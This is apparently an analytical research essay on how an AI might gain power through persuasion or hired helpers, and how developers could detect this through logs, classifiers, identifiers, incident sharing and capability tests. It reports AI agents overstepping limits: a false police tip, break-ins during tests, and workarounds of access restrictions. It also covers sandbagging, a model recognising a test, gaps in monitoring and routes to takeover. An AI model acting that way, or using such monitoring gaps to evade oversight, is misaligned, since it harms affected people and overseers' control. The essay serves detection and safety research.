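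The #Keep4o campaigns offer a little evidence on both sides. Users attached to GPT-4o made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw the model, and at first the company gave in. Six months later it retired the model from ChatGPT anyway. GPT-4o had no known plan, though, and an AI deliberately building a movement might have done better.

### Which signs would come when

In both scenarios the main source of help changes over time, so the visible signs would change too. The table lists the stages in one possible order. The signs are untested inferences from the two posts.

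| Stage | Possible signs | Route | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private approaches to a few useful people | Reports from people who refused; long conversations that keep returning to the AI's own fate | Persuasion-led | The people approached, the developer |
| Building public support | Fake accounts; users campaigning at the model's suggestion | Persuasion-led | Platforms, the developer |
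| Supporters organise | Donations, salaries and task lists that the AI wrote | Mixed | Banks, staff, volunteers |
| A proxy or movement acquires resources | Leases, servers and guards; officials who adopt the AI's drafts against their own earlier views | Coordination-led, resting on earlier persuasion | Banks, auditors, journalists |

An AI that relied on proxies might skip the second stage. Another might go in the opposite direction, like the agent in the pyramid scheme Krook describes, which hires people first and later generates a fringe religion to inspire its followers.

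An investigator who arrived at the last stage would mostly see payments for rent and wages, and might overestimate what freezing an account would achieve, since committed supporters could raise more money within days. The activity would also look lawful by then, because a minister has the authority to approve a data centre and the builders work for an ordinary employer. The investigator would therefore need to find out how the minister came to want the data centre, which could mean reviewing years of conversations.

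### Two scores instead of one label

A single label works for the courier but not for a strategy that changes or relies on several kinds of helper. Another option is to score the whole strategy twice, using the two halves of the removal test. The first score is the share of the help the AI receives that would disappear if payments and instructions stopped. The second is the share that would disappear if people's beliefs reverted. The scores can add up to more than 100% because some helpers would stop in either case.

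Suppose an AI has 100 equally useful helpers, and investigators examine them in January and again in July.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who depend only on pay and instructions | 60 | 30 |
| Helpers who depend only on changed beliefs | 20 | 50 |
| Helpers who need both | 20 | 20 |
| **Lost if payments and instructions stopped** | **80%** | **50%** |
| **Lost if beliefs reverted** | **40%** | **70%** |

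The scores show that in July the AI still relies on pay for half of its help. A single label would hide this, because it would change from coordination-led in January to persuasion-led in July, as if the AI had abandoned one method for another. The scores also show what freezing the account would achieve at each date, which a bank or a government would want to know.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* already uses scores in place of labels, rating eight conditions from 0 to 10 by how much they favour the threat. It calls these ratings highly subjective. For example, it gives 3 for AI's ability to plan over long periods, 8 for how unthinkable shutting AI down would be, and 2 for the protection that any movement around an AI now provides. The ratings describe the world in general rather than the conduct of a particular AI, and the one for planning is probably too low by now.

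Two scores for one AI would also be subjective, because an investigator would have to estimate the score for beliefs from interviews and from what happened when payments stopped. A rough scale of "little", "some" and "most" would be better than percentages, which would imply too much precision. Labels are also easier to use in likelihood ratios than scores are. A sensible compromise is to label each helper and score the strategy as a whole.

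The scores also need weights, because helpers are rarely equally useful. If 99 couriers work for pay and one minister has come to trust the AI completely, a simple headcount would give 99% for pay and 1% for belief, even though the AI could replace the couriers within a week and might never find another minister.

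## What developers can see of the agents they have deployed

If a minister has come to trust an AI completely, the best evidence of how that happened is probably in his conversations with it, which the company that runs the model may have kept. Developers can also see the instructions an agent received, which banks, job boards and social media companies usually can't. A developer could then check what an agent did and whether anyone had told it to.

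### Following one email

Suppose an agent hires the courier by email, and the agent's model runs on the developer's servers. The customer's software sends the model a prompt containing the principal's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "send this email to this address". The software sends the email and confirms to the model that it was sent. When the courier writes back, the software includes his email in the next prompt.

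Because every prompt and answer passes through the developer's servers, the developer could read the instructions, the offer of £60 and the courier's reply. It also knows which account made the requests. But it doesn't see the courier collect the hard drives, and it can't be sure he exists, since the agent might be in a test with an imaginary courier. If the agent asks for a photograph of the drives and the software passes the photograph to the model, the developer will have that too.

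A developer can't see what its customers do with other companies' models, or what people do with models they run on their own hardware. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the trained model for download.

An ability that a developer first notices in its own closed model may later appear in open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor. Investigators would have to rely on banks, hiring sites and social media platforms to find agents that run on those models. But when a developer is still testing a model internally, it may be the only one with any records of what the model does.

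### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much a developer can learn from its records. The study draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public API, and on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a task from start to finish.

To protect customers' privacy, the researchers didn't read the underlying records. Claude read each tool call with its context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged each group's scores. They left out any group with too few tool calls or customers.

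In Claude Code, the median run lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, a duration that only one run in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it came not only from better models but also from users giving Claude harder tasks and trusting it more.

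New users let Claude work without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users, so Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works well for programming, because a user can test the code and undo a mistake. It would work less well for an agent that hires people, because a user can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

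Most of the tool calls from customers' software looked harmless. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly classified calls as having human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible.

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so an email to a courier would presumably also be among the 0.8% of calls classed as irreversible, about 8,000 in the sample. The courier email probably wouldn't have received a high risk score. Agents that sent people meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk, and agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own averaged 2.2. The riskiest group listed, at 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys, though Anthropic believes many such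 cases were security tests. None of the example groups involved hiring.

The study could not have shown much about hiring anyway, because Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same task. If an agent offered the courier a job in one session, rented the storage unit in another and paid him in a third, the study would have treated these as three unrelated actions. It could have connected them in Claude Code, but people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, which extends the period covered but not the range of work.

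The privacy protections create another problem, because the study dropped behaviour that only a few customers' agents showed. This was sensible for a study of ordinary use, but agents that seek power are presumably very rare, so one that was hiring people for itself would probably have been left out of the results even if Claude had scored its actions correctly.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder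 website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) focuses on the police's complaint that Anthropic had taken months to tell them about the tip. The police hadn't known about it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an officer.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That exceeds the agent's authority, but nothing suggests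 that Claude was trying to gain lasting power.

The cases are still a useful test of detection under easy conditions. They came from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal uses, so Anthropic didn't have to guess what a customer's software was doing. In four more serious incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that these models never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. A model that did either would presumably be harder to catch.

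The delay seems to have come more from what Anthropic was looking for than from what it could see. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came from a review that began in July. The review covered cybersecurity tests first, then other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Even then, Anthropic first searched for incidents as severe as the break-ins, and looked for milder ones only after finding none. The 81 days also include any time between finding the tip and reporting it, so detection may have been quicker.

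Anthropic's first scan for the break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the research group formerly called ARC Evals, and it contained a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

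A developer can therefore search an enormous number of records after the fact, but noticing something as it happens is harder. In *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian article that follows TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) takes the October cases as evidence that Anthropic did not know in real time what its agents were doing. Сизов compares the cases to incidents in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites, so the difficulty is probably not limited to Anthropic.

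Anthropic has since added faster checks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. The classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its newer monitoring is reliable. Rijo reports that, by Anthropic's account, the new tools blocked every case in the October report. But Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the result doesn't show how the tools would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic also couldn't cut off its customers' agents from the internet, because many of them need it for their work.

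### Would the same monitoring notice hiring or persuasion?

Monitoring that missed the tip would probably not have noticed hiring any sooner, because a job offer is also a short message to a stranger, sent without breaking into anything. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitors found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, and being clearly dishonest or moving data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. An honest email offering £60 for a delivery fits none of these categories, and neither does an accurate argument against the off-switch bill.

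The people an agent deals with might report a problem. A courier who doesn't get his £60 has a reason to complain, and someone might trace the complaint to the agent. Persuasion could continue for longer before anyone outside the company noticed, because a voter who has changed her mind has nothing to complain about.

A developer who decided to look could easily find the simplest kind of hiring. An agent that posts a job through a hiring site's own MCP server has to call a tool whose name and description show what it does, and a call to a payment tool has to include an amount and a recipient. The developer could search its records for such calls, and a single one would be enough reason to investigate.

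A chatbot needs no tools to persuade the person it is talking to. Suppose that half of an even-handed model's answers about the off-switch bill lean against it, and that 55% of a slanted model's answers do. One answer against the bill is then only 1.1 times as likely to come from the slanted model, which is almost no evidence. But if 550 out of 1,000 answers lean against the bill, the likelihood ratio is

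1.1⁵⁵⁰ × 0.9⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 150

The developer could therefore detect a slant that no individual user would notice. Grouping similar conversations and discarding rare ones, as Anthropic did in February, would work much better for this than for finding a single agent that hires couriers. The calculation assumes that users ask neutral questions, and it doesn't show why the answers are slanted. The cause might be the training data, as it might be for the bias towards AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found.

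### The agent that uses ordinary email

An agent that hires people by email makes the same tool call as one that sends a meeting reminder, and only the text of the email differs. A developer who searched for the names of hiring tools would find agents that used those tools but miss the ones that hired by email.

A language model reading the text should easily recognise an offer of paid work, and Anthropic already has Claude read tool calls in context. The larger problem is that many honest agents make such offers, but the developer can check each offer against the principal's instructions. For example, if agents send a million emails in a day, 10,000 of them offer somebody work, and a second check finds that the instructions clearly cover 99% of those offers, staff have 100 left to review.

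The check depends on how precise the instructions are. An instruction to "sort out the delivery" covers using a courier, whatever the courier is carrying. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to carry out examples on random web pages, which arguably covered filling in a form, so the check might have passed the false tip. Instructions can also reach an agent in ways that the developer doesn't see, for instance if the principal approves a job in a program that never passes the approval to the model.

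An agent also makes tool calls when it persuades people outside a chat window. If it runs 100 fake accounts, it has to publish their posts, and the developer could see one customer's agent writing as a nurse and then as a retired electrician. Platforms have to infer that the accounts belong together. The table compares these activities from the developer's point of view. Its entries are inferences, and nobody has published a test of how well a developer's monitoring detects any of these activities.

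| Activity | What the developer's records would contain | How much it would need to examine | Innocent lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring through a tool made for it | A call that names the job and the pay | One call | A company that hires with AI |
| Hiring by ordinary email | An email call, with the offer in the text | One message and the agent's instructions | Ordinary business email |
| Running fake accounts | Posts in many invented voices | Many calls from one customer | A novelist or a marketing agency |
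| Slanting a chatbot's answers | Ordinary conversation | Hundreds or thousands of answers | Bias from training data |
| Winning over one useful person | A long private conversation | The whole conversation | Friendship or advice |

Detecting the two kinds of persuasion in the last two rows takes opposite methods. A slant across many users shows up in averages, which reveal little about any individual. To find out whether a chatbot had won over one engineer, a person or a program would have to read months of her private conversations, possibly including what she had said about her health or marriage.

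### Agent identifiers

The courier, his email provider and the police in Philadelphia don't have the developer's records. Identifiers are planned for agents that make payments, and one proposal is to put similar ones on agents' emails, posts and forms. Chan and colleagues (2024), whose work Anthropic cites, assess identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible.

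If the false tip had carried an identifier, the police website would have had a record on 18 July of where it came from. That would have helped only if somebody had checked the identifier, and the site had put the tip in spam. An identifier could be more useful to the courier. He could ask the developer whether the agent's principal knew about the job, and the developer could ask the principal without telling the courier who the principal was.

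A developer can label the messages its own products send, but not those from most agents that other companies build on its models, because those companies' software sends them. The companies would have to cooperate, and an open-weight model running on private hardware may have no company behind it that could be required to add labels. As with payments, a missing label would become informative only once most honest agents labelled their messages.

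How much privacy people lose depends on how much the label reveals. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a trade union could discover that they were all dealing with the same person. A different identifier for each recipient would prevent this, but the developer would hold the list that connects them, which a thief might steal or a government might demand. The least revealing label would show only that an AI had sent the message. It would let people stay anonymous when they use an agent to report a crime, but it wouldn't help anyone find the principal. On RentAHuman, it would have corrected the field that listed nearly every client as human.

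### Sharing incidents

Some of the best evidence about agents has come from outside the companies that made them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. KRDO, an American news outlet, reports ten such runs in all, the other one involving an OpenAI model. The institute could compare the two companies' models because it had tested both, and neither company could have made that comparison from its own records.

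Preparing records for outsiders can also help developers find incidents. Anthropic found the January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR. It has also released a full transcript of one incident for other researchers to study.

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". According to Cross, the demand followed the discovery that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. Companies can disclose only what they have noticed, so this requirement wouldn't have helped Anthropic find the false tip sooner.

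Public databases depend on disclosure as well. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September in an international incident monitor, lists break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic revealed a fourth incident eight days later. Published reports also tend to leave out the figures needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Companies could share these figures with almost no loss of privacy for anyone.

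Developers could also share details that link one case to another, such as an email address that an agent used to recruit people, much as American banks may share information about suspected crime. This could reveal a plan carried out with several companies' models. But the address might belong to an innocent business, or to a courier who had done one delivery, and one developer's mistake could lead all the others to ban them. Requiring a person to review each case before sharing it, and deleting the details after a fixed period, would reduce that risk.

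None of this is possible unless the records still exist when somebody asks for them. *Suspending Fable 5 access* reports that Anthropic required customer data for its Claude Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days, so that it could study and stop attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and that the policy had real downsides with customers. If a customer's agent had sent the false tip in July and the developer had deleted its records after 30 days, the records would have been gone for seven weeks by the time the police heard about it.

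## Tests of how well AI models persuade

Logs show what an agent has already done. Before releasing a model, developers can also run capability evaluations, which test what it can do.

Persuasion tests measure several things. If a model argued with a voter about the off-switch bill, researchers could record whether her opinion changed, whether she then signed a petition, how often the model tried to frighten her or make her feel guilty, and whether it agreed to argue at all. A model might change her mind without trying to frighten her, or refuse to argue even though it would have been very persuasive.

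### Policies, funds and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Some participants gave their opinion of a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the rest chose between two invented health supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

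The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group talked to Gemini when it had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Another group talked to Gemini when it had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third group read six one-sided cards and talked to no AI. Comparing the first two groups with the third therefore shows how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided reading, which is less than the conversation's whole effect.

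Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards "changed sides" if they crossed the midpoint. The others "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards the extreme. Everyone then had two chances to act, one in principle and one with money they believed was real. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

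| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
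| Finance: invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had a large effect on beliefs about the funds and a smaller one on beliefs about policy. In the health task, it beat the cards only at getting people to change sides, and only when the researchers had told it to manipulate. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and unhelpful on health.

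The effects on behaviour were smaller. Only the increases in petition signing and bonus investing were statistically significant, and the increase in investing is hard to interpret because participants put the bonus into whatever plan they had chosen. A conversation might have made them more confident in their own plan without persuading them to adopt the AI's.

### Did manipulation work?

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one technique, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. Yet the two conditions didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

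Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. These correlations don't show cause and effect, because Gemini might, for example, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting it. The counts are also approximate, because the model that searched the conversations labelled clear examples correctly 95% of the time but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

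Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative techniques does not consistently predict how successful it is. A developer that searched its records for scare tactics could therefore miss the conversations in which the model was most persuasive. The finding fits the political experiments, in which facts and evidence persuaded people more than other strategies did.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to act even though their views had strengthened less. A developer that tested only Americans' beliefs could therefore badly misjudge what its model would get people in other countries to do.

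### When one model persuades another

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and it would be unethical to let a model defraud them. Researchers therefore often use a second model as the target. In MakeMePay, a game OpenAI has used in its evaluations, one model plays a con artist and the other has an imaginary $100. They talk for up to ten rounds, and the score is the average amount the target gives away.

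In a companion game, MakeMeSay, the persuader has a secret codeword, such as "harbour", and tries to get the target to say it in conversation. In the usual version, the persuader wins only if the target says the word before the persuader does and then can't identify it as the codeword. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) counts a win whenever the target says the word, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

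In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran both games and seven other automated tests on the same fifteen models. They compared the tests' rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the eight reliable tests, the correlation averaged only 0.25. The tests mostly ranked the smallest models as poor persuaders, but among the five most advanced models the average was 0.00, so knowing which of them won one test would be almost no help in predicting which would win another.

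Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. But it refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. A refusal counts as zero, so it came at or near the bottom of both. In another test, models had to write paragraphs supporting a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

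A model that persuades well can therefore get a low score. Suppose one model refuses nine games out of ten and wins 90% of the games it plays, while another never refuses and wins 20%. The first scores 9% and the second 20%. The first model's low score is reassuring about misuse by a human fraudster, who would run into the refusals, but much less so about a misaligned AI, which would have no reason to refuse its own plan. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, and point out that developers can measure ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training.

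### Why a simulated target says little about people

In MakeMePay, a model that gives away its imaginary $100 loses nothing. It also can't ask anyone else whether the offer sounds odd, and it has been trained to be agreeable to whoever it is talking to. Using human players doesn't fully solve the problem. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) adapted the test for people and asked them to be careful with the $100, but also told them that no real money was at stake.

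The target's character also depends on a few lines of instructions. In one of the nine tests, models try to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The test uses two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard. The fifteen models ranked in somewhat opposite orders on the two personas (a correlation of −0.30). A developer could make its model look better or worse by rewriting the persona.

Simulated targets may change the persuader's behaviour too. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with models, the share of Gemini's responses that contained manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when it was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it wasn't. These games are still a cheap way to find out whether a model will attempt a con, but they can't show how many people would be deceived.

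### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's original framework covered persuasion, and a model met its highest threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion as a category in April of that year. It now tracks only risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, without saying which ones it failed. It also wrote that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*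 (2025) adds that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when it dropped the category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but argued that OpenAI should still track it. That seems right for the most extreme case, because a model that met the old threshold could probably persuade people to cause severe harm.

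Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept the category in version 3.1, published in April 2026. The company calls the threshold exploratory and tests models against it using the methods of Akbulut and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2026) says the threshold covers direct conversations between people and AI, so a swarm of fake accounts might fall outside it.

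The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour itself, because few outcomes can be observed before release.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says this is because its approach is still at an early stage and because monitoring after release often works better than testing before it, especially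 against influence operations.

The disagreement between automated tests partly supports OpenAI's argument. An influence operation also depends on accounts and audiences that a test of the model leaves out, and OpenAI uncovered the Dark Clark campaign by monitoring its users. But a developer can't monitor an open-weight model running on somebody else's computers, and monitoring users starts too late if a model persuades the developer's own staff before release.

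OpenAI may change its position again. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said in August that the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The reasons it gave concerned hacking, not persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to the company's new model.

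Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not design their manipulation categories mainly for an AI that persuades people for its own ends. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a form of misuse, and tracks a model's stealth and awareness of its situation in a separate section on misalignment. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer with its research category for long-range autonomy, which includes an AI tricking people when necessary to carry out a long plan that no human is directing.

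### What a high score implies

An AI needs to be good at persuasion to change many minds, so a high score on these tests makes the persuasion-led route more plausible. The same skill would also help an AI recruit a single engineer. It could even help an AI that mostly pays its helpers, because the AI could persuade people to hand over money and use it to hire couriers.

A high score on a persuasion test is weak evidence of whether an AI would seek power by persuading people or by organising them. The score may partly reflect general ability, because models that do well on knowledge tests and follow instructions well also tend to score higher on most of the persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared. Such a model may well be good at organising too, which researchers test separately. Suppose 90% of AIs that relied on persuasion would score highly, and 75% of those that relied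 on paid help would too. A high score would then be only 1.2 times as likely from an AI that relied on persuasion as from one that relied on paid help.

The tests are also short. MakeMePay allows ten rounds, and participants in the Google DeepMind study had to complete only five exchanges. An AI seeking the engineer's help could talk to her every evening for months, and its score in a brief conversation with a stranger might not predict whether it would persuade her.

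A low score on a persuasion test doesn't establish that a model can't persuade people, because the model might have refused the task or deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

None of these scores shows whether a model is seeking power. Researchers told the model which way to argue in all nine automated tests, and in every conversation between Gemini and the participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study. The closest to a test without such instructions was a set of simulated conversations in which Gemini only had to help somebody make up their mind about a policy. Manipulative techniques appeared in 1.9% of its responses, and some of those may have been labelling mistakes. Even a much higher figure wouldn't show that the model was seeking power, because the policies had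 nothing to do with its own future. A better test would give a model an unrelated job, such as planning a user's holiday, and record whether it ever brought up the off-switch bill.

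## Tests of organising and acquiring resources, and how far they differ from tests of persuasion

Organising a delivery takes different abilities from changing a voter's mind. To have hard drives moved into a storage unit, an AI would have to plan the deliveries, give couriers instructions they could follow, check that the drives had arrived, and keep track over several weeks of which couriers it had paid. It would also need money, an account to pay from and computing power to run on.

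Researchers have tests for most of these abilities, but they usually test several at once by having a model run a small business. They have tested the ability to direct people least, because in most of these tests software or a cooperative staff member carries out every order.

### Accounts, money and computing power

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It divides the job into obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. In one task the model must pass the identity checks that financial services use, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

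AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and did worse at copying themselves onto a machine and staying there.

AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that a model which passes them might fail in the real world. But the results are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better on the same tasks. A high score wouldn't be much evidence that an AI would seek power by organising people rather than persuading them, or the reverse, because an AI that used hundreds of fake accounts to persuade people would also need servers and money.

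### A simulated year with a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly at one task over a long period. The models had to run a simulated vending machine. Each step was easy, but the models often got worse at the task as time went on.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to Vending-Bench, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The run ends if the agent fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

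Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages as of 24 September:

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |

Running GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year cost $810 in fees, and running GPT-6 Sol cost $104, so either model would have earned far more than it cost. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

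A low score may not mean a model is bad at business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was being tested and remembered details from the paper about the test. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. It might have been bolder in a real business, where it would have had no reason to think the suppliers were invented.

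### Twenty machines and no bargaining

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which one agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The agent has nobody to bargain with, and purchase costs are fixed. Each day's visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers based customer demand on sales records from a real vending company.

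A simple program that restocked the machines using standard inventory formulas finished with about 211,000 yuan. Of the five models compared with it, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan, and the other four averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. All five made money, but four would have made more by following the formulas.

Many of their mistakes came from poor planning or from forgetting what they had learned, including two that being more persuasive would not have prevented. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to stock four machines with more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same four impossible requests five days later.

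Shi and colleagues ran each model only three times and did not include the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. AutoVend also tests little of what managing people involves. Because the agent restocks a machine with a software command, it doesn't have to deal with workers who arrive late, misunderstand the address or ask for more money.

### Project Vend

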